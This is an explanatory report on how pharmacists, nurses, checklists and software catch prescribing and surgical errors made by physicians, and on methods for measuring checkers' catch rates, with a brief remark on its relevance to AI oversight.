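# How Often Pharmacists, Nurses and Checklists Catch Errors by More Expert Physicians

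## Who checks a physician's work and what each checker knows

In a hospital, people with less medical training than a physician check much of the physician's work. Pharmacists read prescriptions before releasing a drug. Nurses compare the drug with the order at the bedside, and in the operating theatre they count sponges and confirm that the right patient is on the table. A checker here is anyone who examines another person's order or action before or after it takes effect, or a list or computer program used to do so.

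Medical errors are common enough to justify such checks. In *To Err is Human* (2000), an Institute of Medicine committee extrapolated from two large reviews of American hospital records and estimated that medical errors killed at least 44,000 hospital patients a year, and perhaps as many as 98,000. *Reducing and Preventing Adverse Drug Events To Decrease Hospital Costs*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) that draws on hospital studies from 1995, attributes the largest share of medication errors, 39 to 49 per cent, to physicians' orders. Nurses giving the drug account for 26 to 38 per cent, pharmacy dispensing for 11 to 14 per cent and transcription for 11 to 12 per cent.

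The arrangement also interests people who work on AI safety, because many of them hope that humans or weaker AI systems can check the work of more capable AI systems.

### One drug order, from decision to patient

Suppose a physician finds a clot in a patient's leg and prescribes heparin, a blood thinner pumped into a vein. Heparin is among the riskiest drugs used in hospitals, according to PSNet's *Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events* (2019). The dose depends on the patient's weight, and staff must test the blood's clotting often because too much heparin causes bleeding and too little leaves the patient at risk of more clots.

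When ordering a drug, the physician knows more about the case than anyone else, having examined the patient, read the scan and weighed heparin against the alternatives. Few people are in a position to catch an error at this stage. Ordering software may warn about an extreme dose, and a senior physician may look over a junior's order. Pfeiffer, Gut and Schwappach (2018), in *Medication Safety in Oncology Care*, mapped the checks on chemotherapy in three Swiss hospitals, using internal guidelines and interviews with 15 staff, and found the fewest checks at the prescribing stage. Senior physicians reviewed many of the residents' prescriptions, but nobody reviewed the senior physicians' own at that stage. One hospital had a senior physician review every resident's prescription on the ward but not in the outpatient infusion unit, although the same residents worked in both. The physician usually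 entered the patient's weight too, and nobody checked the entry afterwards, though nurses had found wrong weights by chance. The study describes the checks as the hospitals designed them; the researchers did not observe whether staff carried them out.

The next step is transcription. In a paper system, a clerk or nurse copies the order into the record that nurses work from. That person sees little besides the physician's handwriting, and can misread "u" for units as a zero, which multiplies the dose by ten. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) advises nurses and pharmacy staff to treat every unclear order as a potential error and to stop work on it until the prescriber explains (Billstein-Leber, Carrillo and Cassano, *ASHP guidelines on preventing medication errors in hospitals*, 2018). It also advises anyone who takes an order by telephone to read it back, repeating a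 dose of 15 mg as "one-five". Computerised ordering has since replaced much of this copying, which prevents misread handwriting but also means that one fewer person reads the order. By 2016, 95.6 per cent of US hospitals had computerised ordering linked to the pharmacy's system, which is why *Practice-enhancing publications about the medication-use process in 2018* (2020) treats transcription as part of prescribing.

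The pharmacist is often the first person outside the physician's own team to judge the order. ASHP holds that pharmacists must review all orders before anyone prepares or dispenses the drug, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. The pharmacist can see the dose, the patient's other drugs and the recorded allergies, and with an electronic record also the diagnosis and laboratory results, but usually cannot see the patient. A pharmacist who doubts the order can hold it and call the physician. Kendall Hunt's *11.4 Filling and Delivery of Medication Orders* describes how, after approval, a technician or robot fills the order using bar codes and the pharmacist verifies the product before it goes to the ward. However, many wards keep drugs in an automated cabinet, and in an emergency a nurse can override the lock and take a drug that no pharmacist has reviewed. The practitioner in charge then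 has to do the pharmacist's check too.

The nurse at the bedside is the first checker who can see the order, the drug and the patient together. Before starting the heparin, the nurse should confirm two identifiers, such as name and date of birth, and tell the patient what the drug is for, since a patient's confusion sometimes reveals a mistake. Many hospitals also use a scanner that compares the bar code on the drug with the order and the patient's wristband. ASHP points out that if the pharmacy has put its label on the wrong drug, the codes match and the scan passes. The nurse can decline to give the drug. According to MedlinePlus, the US government's health site for patients, the nurse and the rest of the team watch how the patient responds once the infusion is running. By then an error has already reached the patient, but an abnormal clotting test can still help limit the harm from an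 overdose.

### One operation, from booking to recovery

Surgery has a similar chain of people, but a checker can read a written drug order before it takes effect, whereas a surgeon's cut takes effect as the surgeon makes it.

When a patient needs the left knee replaced, the surgeon examines it, looks at the X-ray and fills in a booking form. If the surgeon writes "right" by mistake, the clerk who enters the booking has nothing to compare the form with unless the clinic letter comes with it. Days or weeks later, a nurse at the pre-operative clinic takes a history, lists the patient's drugs and arranges blood tests. The nurse may find that the patient still takes a blood thinner, and can delay the operation until a physician decides what to do. The anaesthetist then judges whether the patient's heart and lungs can tolerate the anaesthetic, and can refuse to go ahead. This check differs from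 most of the others because the anaesthetist is also a physician and knows more than the surgeon about the risks of the anaesthetic.

On the day of a knee operation, a ward nurse compares the wristband, the consent form and the theatre list. The patient is awake and knows which knee hurts, and the surgeon marks the leg. Once anaesthetised, the patient can no longer confirm the side, so the team depends on the mark, the documents and the images. It pauses before the first cut to confirm the patient, procedure and side, usually using a surgical checklist.

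During the operation, nurses count the sponges and instruments and can tell the surgeon to keep the wound open if the count is wrong. They are much less able to tell whether the surgeon has chosen the right implant or is cutting in the right plane. An assisting surgeon may be able to judge that, and a nurse who has seen the same operation hundreds of times may notice a departure from routine without knowing whether there is a good reason for it. In the recovery room, another nurse monitors breathing, blood pressure, pain and bleeding, and can call the surgeon back, which can save the patient's life even though the error has already reached the patient.

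### Kinds of error and kinds of check

The Institute of Medicine committee divided errors into two kinds. In the first, usually called a slip, a planned action is not completed as intended. In the second, a judgement error, the action is completed as intended but the plan was wrong for its aim. A physician who means to prescribe methotrexate once a week for arthritis but picks "daily" from a menu has made a slip. This slip is dangerous because daily methotrexate is used to treat some cancers, not arthritis. A physician who gives heparin for a supposed clot in the lung, when the chest pain comes from a tear in the aorta, has made a judgement error. The heparin may kill the patient even if the dose suits the patient's weight and the label matches the order.

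Some errors do not fit neatly into either category. The committee gives the example of an antibiotic prescribed to a patient with a documented allergy because the physician did not have the record or did not consult it. The plan was wrong, so by the definition this is a judgement error. But anyone with the record and a list of which drugs belong to which family could catch it without a physician's judgement.

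Interception means finding and correcting an error before it reaches the patient. If a physician orders the wrong dose of heparin and a pharmacist corrects it before dispensing, the pharmacist has intercepted the error. PSNet still counts the order as a medication error. Anyone measuring a checker's performance should do the same, because otherwise the errors the checker caught would be missing from the record.

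The two ways of checking come from a framework by Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) in *What are we doing when we double check?* They use "check" only for comparing information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag of chemotherapy. This is a comparison check. It requires attention but very little knowledge, and a bar-code scanner can do it. When a professional instead evaluates an order against his or her own knowledge, Pfeiffer and colleagues call it a "plausibility review", here a plausibility check. Their example is a nurse who reads a prescription and realises, without a second document to compare it with, that the drug needs a different carrier solution.

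In the framework, working out a dose is neither of these, because it generates new information. A check takes place only when somebody compares two results. The distinction matters for the common advice that a second checker should work independently. Two nurses can count pills without knowing each other's number, but they cannot compare a label with a prescription in quite that way, because a person has to read one first and then expects to see the same thing on the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest small tricks to counter that expectation, such as reading an infusion rate from right to left. For a plausibility check they recommend nearly the opposite conditions: a quiet place, no interruptions, and as much use of the checker's knowledge as possible. They doubt that people switch easily between the two kinds of checking, so a question that calls for clinical thought may not help much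 in the middle of a list of items to match.

A rule can turn a plausibility check into a simple comparison. A pharmacist who uses knowledge of methotrexate to stop a daily order for a patient with arthritis is making a plausibility check. In its 2020–2021 recommendations, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) asked hospitals to make their software halt every daily order for oral methotrexate until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. With that rule in place, a program or a technician who knows nothing about arthritis can catch the same error by comparing the order with the diagnosis. The checker no longer needs the expertise that went into the rule, but must be able to see the diagnosis, and the diagnosis in the record must be correct.

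### In what sense the checkers are less expert

Physicians train longer than pharmacists or nurses in diagnosis and choosing treatment, and are more expert in both. It is less clear which group knows the most about drugs, and researchers have tested this.

*A comparison of medical and pharmacy students' knowledge and skills of pharmacology* (Keijsers, Brouwers and colleagues, 2014) tested 451 medical and 151 pharmacy students near the end of their undergraduate training, using the same standardised test. On basic pharmacology, which covers how drugs act and how the body handles them, the pharmacy students answered 77.0 per cent correctly and the medical students 68.2 per cent. Both groups scored about 73 per cent on applied pharmacology. The medical students were much better at writing prescriptions, which pharmacists later have to check, scoring 68.6 per cent against the pharmacy students'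 50.7 per cent.

Pharmacists compare better with general practitioners once both are in practice. Keijsers, Leendertse and colleagues (2015), in *Pharmacists' and general practitioners' pharmacology knowledge and pharmacotherapy skills*, tested 294 pharmacists, general practitioners and trainees of both professions on basic knowledge, applied knowledge and skill in treating patients with drugs. Practising pharmacists scored highest in all three, though their trainees matched them in two. Group averages ranged from 69.3 to 76.5 per cent for basic knowledge and from 70.3 to 79.7 per cent for applied knowledge. They differed most in treatment skills, ranging from 66.3 per cent among general practitioners to 84.7 per cent. Each additional ten years of experience was associated with a 2-point gain in pharmacists' applied knowledge, but also with a loss in treatment skills of 3 points among pharmacists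 and 4 among general practitioners.

The gap looks larger for side effects. *Urgent need to modernize pharmacovigilance education in healthcare curricula*, a literature review, reports two comparisons of final-year students' knowledge about detecting and reporting adverse drug reactions. In one, pharmacy students averaged 5.61 out of 10 and medical students averaged 3.23. In the other, the averages were 8.4 out of 15 for pharmacy students and 3.17 for medical students.

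These written tests did not require anyone to find an error in a real order. General practitioners are also a poor stand-in for a hospital specialist who prescribes the same twenty drugs every week and may know them better than any pharmacist. The scores do show that physicians don't know more about everything. In most domains the averages are within ten points of each other, so many individual physicians will know more about drugs than the pharmacist who checks them, and many will know less.

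*Tracing the prescription journey* evaluates a joint exercise in which medical and pharmacy students noticed the division of labour between them. The pharmacy students corrected the format, doses and instructions on prescriptions that the medical students had written by hand. The medical students asked the simulated patients about much more than their drugs, and some of the pharmacy students found the questions irrelevant.

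A nurse's advantage, by contrast, comes from spending more time with the patient. The physician may see a patient for a few minutes on the morning round, while the nurse is there for the shift. The nurse may know that the patient weighs much less than the chart shows, vomited yesterday's tablets, or has a bruise that has spread since starting heparin. The nurse doesn't need more medical training than the physician to notice these things.

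A check can succeed because the checker has different information from the physician or because the checker can judge expert work. For example, a pharmacist might stop the heparin order because the physician typed 85 kg and an earlier note has 58, which takes a second source of information and hardly any skill. Or the pharmacist might stop it because the symptoms do not sound like a clot, in which case a less expert person has judged an expert's diagnosis and been right. A hospital that records only "heparin order corrected" cannot tell which happened, but it needs to know in order to decide what to spend money on. Better training would help checkers judge expert work, while better access to the record or the patient would give them more information.

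## How to measure the share of errors a checker catches

A pharmacist who checks 1,000 orders and records 20 problems has an intervention rate of 2 per cent. Most published figures about checkers are intervention rates, because pharmacists already log their queries and pharmacies already count their orders. Calculating a catch rate also requires the total number of errors in the orders. If all 20 recorded problems were real, the pharmacist caught 80 per cent of the errors in a set of orders containing 25, but 20 per cent in a set containing 100.

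An intervention rate alone isn't enough to explain why it changed. If pharmacists log half as many problems as last year, physicians may be making fewer errors, or pharmacists may be noticing a smaller share of them.

Nobody knows how many medication errors staff catch across a whole country. *Prevalence and economic burden of medication errors in the NHS in England* (2018) estimates that 237 million medication errors occur each year, of which 66 million could be clinically significant. It says that staff probably catch many errors before they reach the patient, but that the number is unknown.

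Even known error rates depend on what researchers divide by. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry*, the error rate per patient-day was twice the rate per ordered drug, because one wrong drug made the whole patient-day count as an error. Two hospitals with identical checkers could therefore publish rates that differ by a factor of two if one divided by patient-days and the other by ordered drugs.

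### Checkers' own records

The cheapest method is to ask checkers to record the errors they find. These records cover the errors that checkers noticed, thought worth raising and had time to log. They omit the errors checkers missed, and probably many problems that checkers resolved by talking briefly with the physician. They can also include queries about orders that turned out to be correct.

A pharmacy's own records can overstate the share of errors its pharmacists catch. *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services* reports that pharmacists at an online outpatient pharmacy in western China reviewed 552,121 prescriptions in about three years and rejected 81,152, an intervention rate of 14.7 per cent. The pharmacy recorded only six review errors, or 0.0011 per cent. These came to light when pharmacists checked the medicines again at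 dispensing, so the count leaves out any mistake that got past both checks. The true catch rate may therefore be lower than the figure of more than 99.99 per cent that these records imply. At least one of the six was also a needless intervention rather than a missed error.

The same paper reports that 92.58 per cent of prescriptions were appropriate. That figure is based on dividing the number of rejected prescriptions by the number of individual medicines, which was about twice the number of prescriptions. Dividing by the number of prescriptions instead makes the appropriate share 85.3 per cent.

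A checker may also catch an error only after it has reached the patient. Franklin, Reynolds and colleagues (2011), in *Prescribing errors in hospital inpatients*, asked ward pharmacists in three NHS organisations to record each prescribing error and how many wrong or missed doses the patient had before someone corrected it. Without the dose count, a log of catches mixes these late corrections with errors stopped in time.

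### Later review of patient files

Researchers can instead read patients' files afterwards, list the errors and look for signs that staff noticed them. In *Paediatric medication incident reporting*, Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues did this with 7,785 patient records from two Australian children's hospitals. They found 2,224 potentially serious prescribing errors, of which staff had detected 580, or 26.1 per cent. This is a true catch rate, but it covers all staff and cannot be split between pharmacists and nurses.

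The measured share depends heavily on what staff wrote down. In the audit *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, reviewers looked for any documentation that staff had detected an error, such as a note of a corrected order or of a case conference with the parents. This method doesn't count an error as caught if a pharmacist telephones the physician about it and leaves no note. If a nurse speaks up before the physician enters the order, the error never appears in the file. Both gaps make the measured share too low, while errors that both staff and auditors overlooked make it too high.

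Some errors are hard to recognise in a patient's records. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* (Savage, Cornford and colleagues, 2010) compared a review of 75 patients' records at an English hospital with interviews of staff and patients. In the interviews, staff described a physician who scrolled to the wrong patient's name and prescribed for that person. Others had picked the next drug on the menu, such as methotrexate instead of methotrimeprazine. The records review found no wrong-patient orders, and the reviewer could not tell whether a wrong drug came from a menu slip or from ignorance. The review also took about 20 researcher-days.

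The reviewers in both projects were pharmacists. A pharmacist with a file and plenty of time can see that a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys, but can seldom see that the physician diagnosed the wrong disease. Judgement errors of that kind are therefore left out of the denominator, and the projects measure the share caught among errors that another pharmacist could recognise, rather than among all the physician's errors.

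### Incident reports and trigger tools

Hospitals also ask staff to report errors to a central system. These reports can describe how an error happened, but they are nearly useless for counting errors. Li and colleagues found 11,302 clinical prescribing errors at audit, of which 36 had an incident report. Staff had detected 580 of the potentially serious errors and reported 25. The researchers also watched nurses give drugs and saw 2,883 clinical errors, none of which had an incident report, although 144 were associated with actual harm.

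Some hospitals still use these reports to judge whether a safety project worked. *Decreasing Prescriber Errors in a Tertiary Care Pediatric Intensive Care Unit* describes work that continued into 2024, and its main outcome is the number of reported prescribing errors per 1,000 orders. Because staff report so few errors, a small change in their willingness to report can look like a large change in safety.

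Reviewers using a trigger tool search patient records for signals of possible harm, such as an order for an antidote or an abnormal blood test, and read further only where they find one. Franklin, Birch and colleagues tested such a tool against full record review and found a sensitivity of 0.40: it picked up two of the five preventable adverse drug events. Only 4 per cent of its signals corresponded to any adverse drug event. Because the tool relies on signs of harm, it will also miss most errors that a checker intercepted.

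### Direct observation

An observer can follow a nurse on a drug round, write down what the nurse gives, and compare it with the orders afterwards. Flynn and colleagues compared this method with chart review and incident reports for the same 2,556 doses, which contained 457 errors. Observation caught 71 per cent of the 35 errors that were potentially significant for the patient, but it cost more than seven times as much per dose as chart review. Pharmacy technicians collected the data more accurately and efficiently than nurses did. *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, which covers 28 comparisons of methods, also reports that observation found the most problems and incident reports the fewest, though incident reports generally raised fewer false alarms.

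Observation suits checks done with the hands and eyes, such as reading a wristband or counting sponges. It is of little use for judging a physician's choice of treatment. If a nurse correctly gives a drug that the physician should never have ordered, an observer who compares the dose with the order records no error. People may also check more carefully while someone is watching them.

### Planted errors

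The most direct way to know the total number of errors is to insert them on purpose, then count how many the checker finds. Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues (2013), in *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies*, presented 57 hospital pharmacies with three fictitious patients in three rounds. A panel of hospital pharmacists had put 40 errors into the patients' medication records, including wrong doses, duplicated drugs and dangerous combinations, and had used national guidelines to decide in advance how a pharmacist should handle each one. The pharmacists and technicians detected 59 per cent of the errors and handled 57 per cent correctly.

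That result does not carry over directly to real orders. The staff were told to treat the test patients like real ones, but they also had to report their findings to the investigator, so they knew they were being tested and were probably more careful. The panel also chose relevant, unequivocal errors, whereas real orders often leave room for argument. On the other hand, because the patients were fictitious, staff could not catch errors by hearing a patient mention an allergy or seeing that a recorded weight looked wrong.

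The measured catch rate also depends on the mix of errors. A checker who catches 90 per cent of slips and 20 per cent of judgement errors would score 76 per cent on a test with four slips for every judgement error, but 55 per cent on a test with equal numbers of each. Anyone planting errors should therefore report the rate for each type separately. They should also include correct orders, because a checker who objects to everything would catch 100 per cent of the errors.

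The same method works for software. *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems* (Klein, Tsanas and colleagues, 2025) tested electronic prescribing systems in English NHS trusts and found that performance varied considerably between trusts using the same system. A catch rate a supplier measured at one hospital may therefore be wrong for another.

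### Patient outcomes

A hospital can measure whether fewer patients come to harm after it introduces a checker, without counting errors. Preventing harm is the ultimate goal, and this method also includes the harm a checker does by delaying correct treatment. But few errors cause harm. *Relationship between medication errors and adverse drug events* (1995) found 530 medication errors in 10,070 orders on three medical units in Boston over 51 days. Five of those errors led to an adverse drug event. Another 20 adverse drug events involved no error, so a checker looking for errors could not have prevented them. A new checker who intercepted half of the harmful errors would have lowered the total from 25 to 22 or 23, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

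A result of no difference is therefore hard to interpret. In *SUREPILL*, a controlled study that PSNet summarises under the title *Effect of a ward-based pharmacy team on preventable adverse drug events*, pharmacists regularly reviewed surgical patients' medications, but these patients had no fewer adverse drug events than those given usual care. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the pharmacists missed the dangerous errors, the physicians ignored their advice, or there were too few such errors to begin with.

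Counting only errors associated with harm also distorts a catch rate, because errors that a checker stops in time do no harm and are left out. Li and colleagues found 40 prescribing errors associated with actual harm, of which staff had detected 7, or 17.5 per cent. That is lower than the 26.1 per cent for potentially serious errors, but because the stopped errors are missing, it does not show that staff are worse at spotting the most dangerous ones.

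### Four methods on one surgical ward

The choice of method would matter less if all methods found much the same errors. Dean Franklin, Birch and colleagues (2009) tested this on a surgical ward in a UK teaching hospital, in *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry*. They applied four methods to the same 93 patients over four weeks before the ward introduced electronic ordering, and to a new group of 114 patients over four weeks afterwards.

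| Method | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Ward pharmacists checking at the time | 48 | 30 |
| Later file review | 93 | 105 |
| Trigger tool | 0 | 2 |
| Spontaneous reports | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct errors, all methods together | 135 | 127 |
| Distinct errors as a share of orders | 10.7% | 7.9% |

The four counts before electronic ordering add up to 142, but there were only 135 distinct errors. The extra seven are repeat counts of errors that more than one method found, so the pharmacists and the file reviewers had at most seven errors in common. The pharmacists therefore missed or did not record at least 86 of the reviewers' 93 errors, and the reviewers missed at least 41 of the pharmacists' 48.

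The pharmacists found 36 per cent of the 135 known errors. If all 135 were real errors, their true catch rate was at most 36 per cent, because any errors that all four methods missed would raise the total. With electronic ordering, the pharmacists' share of the known errors fell to 24 per cent.

The estimated effect of electronic ordering also depended on the method used to count errors. The rate of prescribing errors fell by 50 per cent according to the pharmacists' records, 12 per cent according to file review, and 26 per cent according to all four methods together. Electronic ordering may have removed mainly the kinds of error that pharmacists notice, such as incomplete or illegible orders. It may also have changed how the pharmacists worked, so that they noticed or recorded fewer of the errors that remained. In that case, part of the 50 per cent reduction reflects a lower catch rate,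 not better prescribing. The published counts do not show which explanation is correct, and a study of one ward with no comparison ward cannot rule out the effects of other changes between the two periods.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a total from two incomplete counts. Ecologists use it for animals. Suppose the pharmacists find some errors and the reviewers then search separately. If the reviewers come across a tenth of the pharmacists' errors, they have presumably also found about a tenth of all errors. This gives the formula

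total = first count × second count / overlap

If the overlap on the surgical ward before electronic ordering was as large as possible, the total would be 48 × 93 / 7, or about 638 errors. The pharmacists would then have caught 48 of the 638, less than 8 per cent.

The estimate of 638 errors is not credible. The ward's 135 known errors were 10.7 per cent of its orders, so there were about 1,260 orders, and 638 errors would be roughly one for every two. The estimate also depends on very few cases. If the single spontaneous report concerned an error that another method had also found, the overlap drops to six and the estimate rises to 744. Chapman's adjustment, a standard correction for small samples, lowers the original estimate to about 575.

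The data also break the formula's assumptions, which is a larger problem. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that used capture-recapture on hospital databases, lists these assumptions. Both sources must use the same definition of a case, cover the same closed population in the same period, and be independent of each other. Researchers must also be able to tell when two records describe the same case.

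On a ward, a pharmacist who finds an error usually gets it corrected, so the reviewers may see only the corrected order and miss the error. The two groups also look for different things. A pharmacist may query a dose after talking to the nurse, while a reviewer with the complete file may notice that nobody acted on a blood test two days later. Both effects shrink the overlap between the groups' findings, so the formula overestimates the total number of errors. But if some errors are obvious and others obscure, both groups find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the formula underestimate the total.

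Gavan, Camacho and colleagues, in *Estimating Undetected Medication Errors at Care Transitions*, use another method to study medicines reconciliation, in which staff compare a patient's hospital orders with the drugs the patient was already taking. Reconciliation had detected errors in 13.3 per cent of 44,496 orders at admission. They divide this rate by one minus 0.13, a figure from a meta-analysis, to estimate a true error rate of 15.3 per cent, which implies that reconciliation catches 87 per cent of errors.

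The abstract describes 0.13 as the relative reduction in errors, which is the share that reconciliation removes. The arithmetic makes sense if 0.13 is instead the share that remains, but under the abstract's definition, a more effective check would appear to miss more errors. Dividing 13.3 per cent by 0.13 does not fix the estimate, because it would imply that 102 per cent of orders contain an error. The two inputs probably come from settings too different to combine.

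### Two checks in a row

Hospitals seldom rely on one checker, so a designer also needs to know what a second one adds. If the first checker catches a share *p* of the errors and the second catches a share *q*, the share that gets past both is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A check that catches 59 per cent of errors, as the Dutch pharmacies' did, leaves 41 per cent. Two such checks would leave 0.41 × 0.41, or about 17 per cent, provided that everyone who finds an error also gets it corrected.

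The formula assumes, often wrongly, that the second checker is as good at finding the errors the first one missed as at finding errors in general. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each checker catches 90 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each checker catches 28 per cent. Each checker still catches 59 per cent overall. But the first removes most of the easy errors, leaving the second with mainly hard ones, so 26 per cent of errors get past both instead of the 17 per cent given by the formula. If the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, 41 per cent get past both.

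In an independent double check, two people complete the whole check separately, which keeps the second from trusting the first's result but does not give their mistakes the statistical independence required by the formula. Two nurses who separately calculate a heparin dose from the same wrong weight will get the same wrong dose. A second checker with different information or training can do better than the formula predicts. If one checker catches only wrong doses and another only wrong patients, each may have a modest catch rate while the two together miss very little.

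A hospital should therefore measure *q* on the errors that the first check missed. It can do this by planting errors before the first check and following each one through both checks. Testing the two checkers separately and multiplying the results will usually overstate what a second, similar checker adds.

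## Pharmacists checking prescriptions

A community pharmacist who sees only the prescription cannot find errors that show up only in the patient's electronic record, even if they have the same training as a hospital pharmacist who can see that record.

### The steps of verification

A full check covers the ten points below, though pharmacists do not all take them in this order.

| Step | Question | Information needed besides the order |
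|---|---|---|
| Identity | Is the order for the right patient? | The patient's record, to see whether the drug makes sense for this person |
| Drug | Does the product exist in this form and strength? | A reference book |
| Dose | Is the dose within the usual range? | A reference book, and for a child the age and weight |
| Route | Is the product suitable for swallowing, injecting or whatever the order specifies? | A reference book |
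| Frequency | Is the interval between doses right for this drug? | A reference book |
| Allergy | Has the patient reacted to this drug or a related one? | The allergy record |
| Interaction | Is the drug dangerous in combination with another? | A full list of current drugs |
| Kidney function | Can the patient's kidneys clear this dose? | A recent blood test |
| Duplication | Does the patient already take this drug or one like it? | A full list of current drugs |
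| Indication | Does the patient have a condition that this drug treats? | The diagnosis |

A pharmacist can often check the drug, dose, route and frequency with only the order and a reference book. The other six steps depend on information about the patient. Any pharmacist can see two interacting drugs if they are on the same prescription, but if the patient gets one from a hospital clinic and the other from a general practitioner, each prescription will look correct.

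A pharmacist who completes all ten steps can still miss a drug that the physician forgot to prescribe, because there is no order to check. To find that error, the pharmacist needs a list of what the patient was taking at home.

*Prescribing errors in electronic prescriptions for outpatients intercepted by pharmacists* (Yang, Liao and colleagues, 2019) describes a women and children's hospital in Xiamen, China, where pharmacists reviewed every outpatient prescription before dispensing. The pharmacists had little information beyond the prescription and the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. The researchers did not count prescriptions for the wrong patient or the wrong duration, because these errors can't be identified from an outpatient prescription. They also did not count omitted drugs, because the patient might have a supply at home.

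The Xiamen pharmacists reviewed about 60 prescriptions an hour and found 534 errors in 510 of 150,611 prescriptions, or 0.34 per cent. In nearly half of the errors, the physician had left out a secondary diagnosis. Wrong doses accounted for 135 errors, of which 115 were typing slips, such as entering the wrong unit. Physicians had intended the other 20 doses, because their knowledge was out of date or they were unfamiliar with the drug.

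### What hospital pharmacists find

*Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of EQUIP, a project on prescribing errors funded by the General Medical Council, which regulates physicians in the UK. On seven weekdays about a month apart, pharmacists in 20 hospitals in north-west England recorded the errors they found during their usual checks. Two panels, each with two clinicians and two pharmacists, then confirmed that each record described a real error and judged how serious it could have been.

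The pharmacists checked 124,260 orders for 26,019 patients and found 11,235 errors in 10,986 of the orders (8.8 per cent). The panels rated 7.3 per cent of the errors as potentially serious or life-threatening. In 28.5 per cent of the errors, the physician left out a drug that should have been prescribed on admission. The dose was too low in 10.9 per cent and too high in 8.4 per cent.

Few of the errors concerned the choice of drug. Allergies, contraindications, interactions, drugs continued after a bad reaction and drugs prescribed unintentionally together made up 5.2 per cent of the errors, and unintentional prescriptions were more than half of that. Either physicians seldom choose the wrong drug or pharmacists seldom recognise or challenge a wrong choice, and a record of only the errors caught cannot show which.

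*An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009), EQUIP's final report, says that pharmacists intercepted almost all the errors before they could affect patients. The GMC's *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* makes a similar claim but also credits nurses and senior doctors. The count included only errors that pharmacists had found, so it can't show what share of all errors they caught. On the surgical ward that Dean Franklin and colleagues studied, pharmacists found at most 36 per cent of the errors.

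EQUIP has little evidence about what happened to the patients affected by the errors that pharmacists found. The recording form had a section for actual harm, but pharmacists rarely completed it, and the researchers could not analyse it. The pharmacists collected data only during weekday shifts and also reviewed orders from the preceding hours, so some patients may have received a wrong dose before anyone checked.

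The first-year physicians whom Dornan and colleagues interviewed relied heavily on pharmacists and nurses to find and correct their errors. The interviews do not show whether this made them less careful. If it did, a check would reduce errors by less than its catch rate suggests. For example, if physicians made 20 per cent more errors because they expected someone to catch them, a check that catches half of all errors would leave 60 per cent of the original number rather than 50.

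A hospital in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, had an intervention rate close to EQUIP's, but its rate included interventions that corrected no physician error. Alwadie, Naeem and colleagues (2021), in *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)*, counted 14,144 interventions on about 155,649 inpatient orders, or 9.1 per cent, and examined 2,405 of them. In 577 of those, nearly a quarter, the physician had made no clinical error, and the pharmacist had replaced one standard bag of potassium chloride with another because a committee had approved the automatic substitution. The pharmacists had also documented two-thirds of the interventions in the sample incorrectly, which Alwadie and colleagues attribute to fatigue from logging so many.

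A category with no recorded errors needs the same caution. *Evaluation of pharmacist's interventions in a Hospital Pharmacy* (Butt, Feeroze and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 months of records from a hospital in Karachi, Pakistan, that dispensed about 12,300 prescriptions, many of them for children. Pharmacists recorded 849 wrong doses and 230 wrong routes, but only one wrong drug and no contraindicated drugs. Physicians who wrote 849 wrong doses probably also prescribed at least one contraindicated drug. The pharmacists may have missed such errors or recorded them under another heading.

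*Pharmacists' interventions in prescribing errors at hospital discharge* (2010) covers 7,920 electronic discharge orders at a teaching hospital in north-west England. Pharmacists identified 664 errors, or 8.4 per 100 orders. Errors in choosing the drug made up 29.4 per cent of these, against 5.2 per cent in EQUIP, although the two projects may have defined the category differently. The pharmacists corrected 83 per cent of the erroneous orders without consulting a physician, which suggests that the right answer was usually already in the record and that they did not have to overrule a physician's judgement.

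### Errors by junior and senior physicians

EQUIP also recorded each prescriber's grade. Consultants are fully trained senior physicians. The last column below is the number of potentially serious errors divided by the number of orders, so it also reflects how often each grade makes any error.

| Grade | Orders | Orders with an error | Potentially serious errors per 1,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
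| First year after medical school | 50,016 | 8.6% | 6.5 |
| Second year | 34,712 | 10.2% | 7.1 |
| Specialty trainees | 16,763 | 8.1% | 6.7 |
| Career-grade physicians below consultant | 4,374 | 6.4% | 4.1 |
| Consultants | 3,218 | 4.8% | 5.6 |

Ashcroft and colleagues found that first- and second-year physicians had more than twice the consultants' odds of making an error, after adjusting for the stage of the hospital stay and whether the order was electronic. The gap is much narrower for potentially serious errors, but the consultants' rate is based on only 18 such errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 9 per 1,000.

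Dornan and colleagues' earlier report gives the consultants' error rate as 5.9 per cent, but the later publication gives 4.8 per cent. The later figure is probably better. Both publications give an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.90 between first-year physicians and consultants, which fits the later table well, while the earlier table would give about 1.45.

A more serious problem is that EQUIP recorded the grade of whoever wrote the order, and senior physicians often tell juniors on ward rounds what to write. If a consultant chooses the wrong treatment and a first-year physician writes it down, EQUIP counts the error against the first-year physician. Consultants wrote less than 3 per cent of the orders, and pharmacists did not record the prescriber's grade for another 11 per cent. The consultants' low error rate may also be partly due to pharmacists, who may query an unusual order from a new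 physician but assume that a consultant had a reason for it.

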